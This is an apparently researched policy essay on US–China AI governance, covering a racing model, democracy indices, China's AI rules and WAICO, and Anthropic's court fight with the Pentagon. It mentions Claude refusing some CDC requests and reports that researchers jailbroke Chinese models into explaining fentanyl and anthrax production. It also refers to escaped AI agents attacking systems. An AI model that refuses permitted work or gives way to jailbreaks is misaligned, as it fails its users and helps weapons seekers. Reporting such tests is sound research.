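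If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a 12-month lead matters little, and the drawbacks of export controls matter more, including the incentive they give China to make its own chips. Ding is probably right that AI will be slow to change factories and armies. His argument is less convincing for hacking, because a new hacking ability is software that a government can use immediately. Anthropic's worry that China's government might have been the first to get a model like Claude Mythos Preview is therefore reasonable, and Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws give that worry some support.

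### Why the other side might not slow down

The 2028 paper argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions. Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer, citing the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

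In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

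Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount d. The second team can still win by cutting its safety to just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as s − d is no more than s(1 − e), so the most safety that the leader can afford is

s = d / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest possible enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise this to 0.6. Anthropic is therefore right that a bigger lead can help, and the passage that Ding quotes doesn't show otherwise, because it concerns the number of teams. But a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the safety level unchanged. The model is very simple and leaves out treaties and what the winner does next,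 but it shows why China's reaction to the policies that create the lead matters, and Anthropic's paper doesn't consider that reaction.

Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI that matches people at most tasks, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will also undermine cooperation on safety. One proposed way to verify an agreement is to have chips record how their owners use them, but China is unlikely to welcome such monitoring by a country that is trying to restrict its access to chips.

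The nuclear record gives some support to each side. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused a deal that would have left it without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs, and it tested its own three years later. The first SALT agreements came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. But the two countries abolished a class of missiles in 1987, after the United States put new ones in Europe. Strength can help in negotiations, but a country that is far behind has little reason to sign a treaty that would keep it there.

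Hostile language may make this worse. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 letter in The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei described it as a "grave danger". Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about export controls, but he would begin with what both countries stand to lose. Beijing has still continued to talk to Washington about AI incidents.

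*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Tokyo-based Toda Peace Institute, objects on behalf of countries outside Amodei's proposed coalition. It agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger and concludes that governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". It proposes starting a UN General Assembly process on verifying what frontier developers do, giving the countries most exposed to cyberattacks and biological risks a central part in setting testing standards, and letting a body with wider legitimacy restrict the most dangerous systems. This plan is fairer than Amodei's coalition but would be much harder to enforce without American consent.

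### The case for preferring a democratic lead

Anthropic's best reply is that someone will lead in AI, and it would be worse if an authoritarian government did. Repression has always needed large numbers of people to watch, inform and arrest, and some of them refuse. AI could replace many of them. A government that voters cannot remove could then become permanent, and it could sell the same tools to other authoritarian governments.

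This danger may be smaller than Anthropic suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. Ding thinks Anthropic's fear reverses the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy, but makes the same mistake of expecting a technology to determine a country's politics. But even clumsy automated repression could do terrible harm, and people who have a choice have good reason not to want those who develop it to lead in AI.

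The second half of the reply is that democracies can correct themselves. An American company or president may misuse AI, but voters, courts, Congress and the press can stop them. Amodei does not take this for granted, and in his June essay he worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and ending the government's practice of buying, for mass analysis, personal data that it would otherwise need legal authority to collect.

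He would require members of the coalition to have safeguards like these. The United States, the coalition's natural leader, does not yet have them, so it would not qualify on his own terms. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic hopes that a large lead would give democracies time to set the rules for frontier AI, but the US administration rejects global rules and has avoided general ones at home. It is also unclear how far the administration would use AI companies for its own military and political purposes. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while he helps to arm a president who had just invaded another country. People abroad who are harmed by a president's foreign policy cannot vote against it, as Americans eventually can.

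### How democratic is the home government?

The claim that democracies correct themselves depends on how well American institutions are working, which several organisations try to measure. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country detailed questions, such as how far the government censors the media. Usually five or more experts answer each question, and V-Dem combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers limits on the government and the rule of law as well as elections. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a British research company, publishes a third index.

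All three scored the United States lower for 2025 than for 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 3% |
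| EIU Democracy Index (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

The United States fell about three times as far on V-Dem's liberal index in 2025 as any other country. It dropped to 51st of 179, below every other member of the G7. In more than 25,000 yearly scores going back to 1789, V-Dem found only 36 larger falls, the largest of them in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. V-Dem gives a 68 per cent probability that the true 2025 score lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Its best estimate for 2024 is well above that range, so a fall of some size is very likely.

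The other two indices fell much less, probably in part because each organisation combines its answers differently. Freedom House adds up 25 scores, so a sharp decline in a few has a limited effect on the total. V-Dem's liberal index gives more weight to limits on executive power, which fell most.

Scholars also dispute whether experts are reliable judges. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little of the worldwide decline that experts had reported when they used more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic or stricter. Researchers at V-Dem replied that many objective measures miss subtler ways that governments weaken democracy. The dispute concerned a gradual global trend before 2025, so it is a reason for caution about the exact American score but does not refute it.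 However, all three indices rely heavily on expert judgement, and they could be wrong in the same direction if American experts share a dislike of Trump.

The details matter more to the argument about AI than the ranking does. According to Pew, V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president fell to their lowest levels in over a century. By contrast, V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes elections as largely unaffected "for now", but V-Dem scores most aspects of elections only in years when a country holds national ones, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem called the November 2026 midterms a critical test.

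American voters cannot replace the president before November 2028. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet, the country will need checks that work within months, such as congressional investigations and court orders. V-Dem thinks these checks have weakened the most, but the Senate's refusal to override state AI laws showed that they have not disappeared.

China remains far less democratic than the United States. V-Dem scores it at about 0.04 and Freedom House gave it 9 out of 100 for 2024, so the indices support Anthropic's view that a Chinese lead would be worse. They give much less support to the idea that other countries can safely leave the rules to Washington. If being democratic entitles a country to help write the rules, the other six members of the G7 have a better claim than the United States.

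### Whom people would trust with the rules

People in other countries seem to be wary of both the United States and China. In early 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, and published the results that October in *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which probably helped its score, and Pew did not survey China. Pew asked about governments, so the results don't show how much respondents trusted OpenAI or Anthropic.

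Amodei's coalition would have to attract many of these countries, but in a typical one, little more than a third of people trusted the United States, its leading member. Even fewer trusted China, so Altman was right that few people want an authoritarian version. But more people trusted the EU than either country, so he was wrong that they had only two choices in mind. The EU has a binding AI law but no developer that matches the American leaders, so it has less of a lead to protect.

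## China's offer, its domestic rules and its developers

China has binding AI rules and several developers close to the frontier. Its government, unlike Trump's, says it wants countries to govern AI together. Anyone who distrusts Altman and Amodei because of their profits and their government has reason to ask the same questions about DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

### A seat for the countries left out

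China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan was non-binding and had 13 points about cooperation, including help for poorer countries with computing infrastructure and support for the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It also proposed testing for AI risks and sharing information about threats, much as Altman and Amodei did in New York 14 months later.

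At the same conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, intended to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese state television reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July.

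The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. WAICO had 38 founding members by then but was still being set up. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China would work to get it running, with a focus on practical help for developing countries, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South", the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In November the state-run Economic Daily argued that these countries were badly under-represented in AI governance. They are, and they are even worse represented in AI itself. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing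 power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. António Guterres's warning at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" therefore also applies to China, the host.

China's offer matches what many governments want. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Laos and Ethiopia could join WAICO as founders, whereas Amodei would admit less democratic countries to his coalition only once they met its standards.

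Few of these countries seem to be choosing China over America, though. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI's opportunities, so the two powers have followings of about the same size.

The members' gains are less clear. WAICO's stated aims do not include inspecting developers or stopping a dangerous model. Cameroon, another founder, will probably have no more say over DeepSeek's next training run than Australia has over OpenAI's. China has built the organisation outside the UN, although Xi has urged the UN to lead on AI regulation.

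The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, thinks the offer is mainly about status and markets. It notes that China's 2017 AI strategy named a stronger international position as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. It also quotes an official commentary saying that a more recent Chinese safety framework was meant to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Kratsios offers American technology to developing countries for similar reasons. The training places could still help the people who get them.

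### What Chinese law controls

China's binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Their chatbots must not produce material that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image, promotes terrorism or stirs up ethnic hatred. Providers must also respect copyright and take steps to prevent discrimination.

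A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Filing works much like a licence, because a company can't lawfully offer such a chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. Officials have tested models from Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, with politically sensitive questions. So China already has something like the power that Amodei wants Washington to have, but uses it mainly against dangers other than the ones he has in mind.

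A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, and the first group, violations of core socialist values, includes both subversion and terrorism. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and its model must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set, made up of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. The last requirement stops a company from complying by having its model avoid politics altogether, so the model has to discuss China in terms the government accepts.

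A pass mark of 90 per cent might be reasonable for insults or bad legal advice, but it would be far too low for help with a biological weapon, where one correct answer could be enough. The standard did mention malware, and a 2024 version mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left those weapons out, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a safety test by CAICT, a government-linked research institute, which put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

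This approach treats weapons risk as a matter of forbidden content. A content test checks whether a model will print a dangerous recipe. The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI favour try to measure how much closer a person would get to a working weapon with the model than with a search engine. A model could pass a content test but fail one of these by helping with many steps that each look innocent.

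Some of these rules, such as the ban on harming the country's image, do little except protect the Communist Party. Others, such as the rule against discrimination, would look normal in a democracy. The security assessment is a mixture, since it makes a company test its model before the public can use it but also lets the state decide which political opinions the model may express.

The labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also serve both purposes. Companies must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label. The labels should help people recognise a faked video of a relative asking for money. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The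 police could use the record to find a fraudster or the maker of a video mocking Xi.

An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening safety regulation, but it sets no tests or limits for frontier models. China still has no comprehensive AI law. The government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

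The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company only develops or uses internally. That gap matters after the summer's accidents, because the rules would not have applied if a Chinese developer's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a private test. Ordinary laws against hacking would have applied, as they do in the United States.

### What the developers promise and publish

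In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. They promised to look for severe risks by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up safety teams. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these promises closely resembled those of Western developers. Zhipu had already joined the international pledge that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The pledge required each company to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, describing which risks would be intolerable and what it would do about them. Most of the American signatories met the deadline, but Zhipu did not.

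China has people who know how to write such a framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a detailed one in July 2025 with the safety consultancy Concordia AI, including thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But commercial developers have been slower to commit. After the 2026 World AI Conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that China's frontier developers generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". A company that does only what the regulator requires will mostly work on content if that is mostly what the regulator checks.

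China Media Project's tests in late 2025 fit this explanation. With a simple trick in English, its researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. The trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it. This was a demonstration rather than a careful measurement, and both companies have released newer models. But DeepSeek's own technical papers also showed that people could get round its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for publishing this unflattering figure. It said that an extra "risk control system" fixed the problem, but China Media Project had tested the model on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running.

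Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power undermine safety in China. This is plausible, since safety tests and training need the same scarce chips, and engineers already spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. But the argument also suits companies that want the limits lifted, and it doesn't explain why a company would fail to block a trick that has been known for three years.

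The developers' weaker safeguards matter more because they give so many models away. Anyone can download, use and modify an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, as Stanford HAI explains. They can then run the model outside the developer's app. This benefits a hospital or a small government that wants to keep its data private. But the CAC's assessment mainly governs services inside China, and a developer cannot recall a model that people abroad have downloaded. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot released a rival model ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated the release as a sign of how fast that gap was closing.

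Chinese developers can be blunt in public. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a summit in Beijing about competition with America and the future of AI (transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Egypt Independent reported that Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent at best, and called even that "very optimistic". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thought the gap might be growing. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Lin also predicted that AI would train AI, and wanted AI to have a strong safety education.

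None of this challenged the government. A complaint about the shortage of chips even supports its case against export controls. Criticising regulators is more dangerous. In October 2020, Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, publicly accused China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Days later they halted a share sale by his payments company, Ant Group, that would have been the largest in history, and in 2021 the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. A Chinese developer who thought the state was reckless about AI would have good reason not to publish an essay saying so.

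### How China answered the call to slow down

Amodei's September essay warned against a Chinese lead in AI, so Beijing was unlikely to welcome it. Two days later Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

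Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) then accused the American companies of trying to keep their hold on the market, pointing out that they were buying more computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. Gomez made much the same argument from Canada. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

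The experts are right that both sides want to stay ahead, and Amodei asked for tighter export controls. But the two sides disagree about whether the government should limit what American companies build. That disagreement matters to China too, because an escaped American AI agent could attack Chinese computers.

By December the Chinese response had become more specific. At a forum in Hong Kong that Kanchwala describes, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to be set by evidence and market forces rather than by powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped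 progress, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

These men rejected the slowdown but accepted many of the measures proposed with it. Amodei also takes aviation as his model, and Altman and Bengio asked the Security Council for better incident reporting. Gao makes an exception for systems that rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's fear of AI that builds its successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit. This is the weak point in Gao's approach, because regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can tell which ones they are.

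Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Incident reporting is one answer, since either country could warn the other about an escaped agent without giving up any chips. A joint pause would be harder. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described a proposal under which frontier developers in several countries would stop together, with effective verification. Such a pause would preserve any American lead that existed when it began, even though that would not be its purpose.

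DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do not appear to have answered Amodei publicly, and they had little to gain by doing so. If the American companies slowed down alone, the Chinese companies would catch up, and if Beijing agreed to a joint slowdown, they would hear from Beijing.

### Agreement on paper

China and the United States sound further apart in their official statements than in their policy documents. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 of these documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They collected the texts in April 2024 from a database of digital policy, a report on AI safety in China, and the developers' own papers. Most dated from 2023 or later. They left out local laws and international declarations to focus on what each country's government and companies told people at home.

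The researchers labeled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or type of governance each one discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved differences between their judgments by discussion. They called the overlap "strong" if most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if the passages mostly diverged.

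| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Fragile systems, bias, models nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, tests by simulated attack |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data or computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

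The overlap on risks is encouraging because it gives the two governments something to negotiate about. But they agree most strongly on points that require the least from them, such as the need for reliable AI, which hardly anyone disputes. They diverge on disclosure, liability and limits on computing power, which could force a company to reveal information, pay for damage or stop.

Even "moderate" can hide a large difference. American companies had promised outside testing because independent testers might find problems the company had missed. In a white paper, Alibaba treated an outside assessor as an option for a company that couldn't do the assessment itself. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for the security of the state, so a Chinese and an American official could both sign a promise of AI safety and mean quite different things.

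The researchers did not statistically check how consistently they had marked the passages, and they warn that documents may not show what governments do in practice. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from White House and agency documents. Many of these were from the Biden order that Trump had revoked before the study appeared, so a large part of the American policy it found in agreement with China's was no longer in force. The Chinese passages included some from two draft AI laws written by scholars, which China has never enacted. A country's published policy can show what it might accept in a negotiation, but other countries would need to see its laws enforced, or its developers inspected, before relying on it.

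### Which doubts carry over to China

The doubt about money applies equally to Chinese developers. At times in 2026, investors valued Zhipu at more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars (about $128 billion), roughly 1,200 times its 2025 revenue of $106 million. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Zhipu's shares fell 40 per cent in two days, Fortune (2026) reported. A company with such a high valuation relative to its revenue can hardly delay a model while a rival releases one. DeepSeek wanted to at least double every department in pursuit of AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). These companies are also no more neutral between states than Anthropic is, since their government openly treats AI as a source of national strength.

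Doubts about independence are stronger in China. Amodei published his call for a slowdown under a president who opposed it, and another after that president had threatened him. Outside researchers and journalists also exposed OpenAI's failures. Chinese researchers or journalists who embarrassed a developer the state valued would take a much greater risk. Open weights make up for this a little, because anyone abroad can download a Chinese model and test it more thoroughly than Anthropic lets the public test Claude. But the weights do not show how the developer trained the model or what its agents did in private tests.

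The charge of regulatory capture mostly doesn't apply to Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot haven't offered to write the world's safety standards or asked for permission to slow down together, and companies that give their models away are unlikely to form a cartel. Chinese developers also don't have the Americans' problem of asking for rules that their own government refuses to make. Beijing already decides which chatbots the public may use, and it could add a serious test for biological weapons or loss of control to the assessment it requires. It could do this without winning over the developers first, so their sincerity matters much less than Altman's or Amodei's. Other countries would mainly need to know whether Beijing wanted such a test and whether anyone outside China could check the results.

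## Whether a developer can refuse its own government

A company that wants to guard the public against dangerous uses of AI may have to refuse its own government. Jack Ma's experience suggests what a Chinese developer could expect. In the United States, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to allow the Department of Defense two uses of its Claude models, and the court cases that followed made much of the evidence public.

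### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

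Anthropic's rules for the department were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had to trust the department to respect these limits, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do or shut down a model running on the department's systems.

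In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". An agency could, for example, combine millions of people's purchases, movements and messages into individual profiles.

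Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they can't do without it.

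Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had already offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

### What the refusal cost

The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

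Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

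The administration did not behave as though it feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### What the rivals accepted

In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements of the same size as Anthropic's. Hegseth later told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. By then, xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

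OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Altman said the contract respected much the same two limits as Anthropic's. But OpenAI's published terms allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This clause adds no restriction beyond the government's existing rules, and the department can rewrite its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a promise that the department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, which was closer to what Anthropic had wanted.

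In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just signed up his customer, but the deal's wording on weapons gives his complaint some support. Some of OpenAI's own employees joined Google employees in a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which also lists briefs from retired military officers and 149 former judges.

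### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under the second. Congress passed the first law when it was worried about foreign attacks on military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers what "any person" might do.

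Lin, a judge in San Francisco, suspended the sanctions under her jurisdiction in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The department had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years, and first raised the idea of a supply-chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute.

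Lin also found that the government's reasons had changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

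The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing one company's possible financial losses against the needs of a department in "an active military conflict", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

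Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He thought it didn't matter that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department can't keep using old versions for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

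That concern has some basis, because in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a government health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but a similar refusal in battle could get people killed. However, any developer's model might refuse a task unexpectedly, so the risk is a poor reason to single out Anthropic. It is a good reason to test models thoroughly, and the department tests each new version of Claude before using it.

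Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. This seems the better reading, because saboteurs usually hide their intentions, while contract terms are disclosed to the other party. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

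The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while Katsas thought it had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. Katsas's view is worse for a developer that wants to be independent, because it would let a defence secretary lawfully treat an openly stated limit as a threat to national security. If Lin is right, officials broke the law and the next company they punish can expect to win in court.

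For now, Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the government's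 favour (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. The ban's six-month phase-out allowed the armed forces to keep using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which would mean that the Pentagon was using the model in a war shortly before designating it a security risk.

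The military confirmed that it was using AI and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This would have kept the use within Anthropic's terms, which banned autonomous killing but allowed software that helps a person choose targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, and they may have prepared some targets months earlier, so the rate doesn't prove that human approval was a formality. But the military's statement reveals little about how carefully anyone checked the targets.

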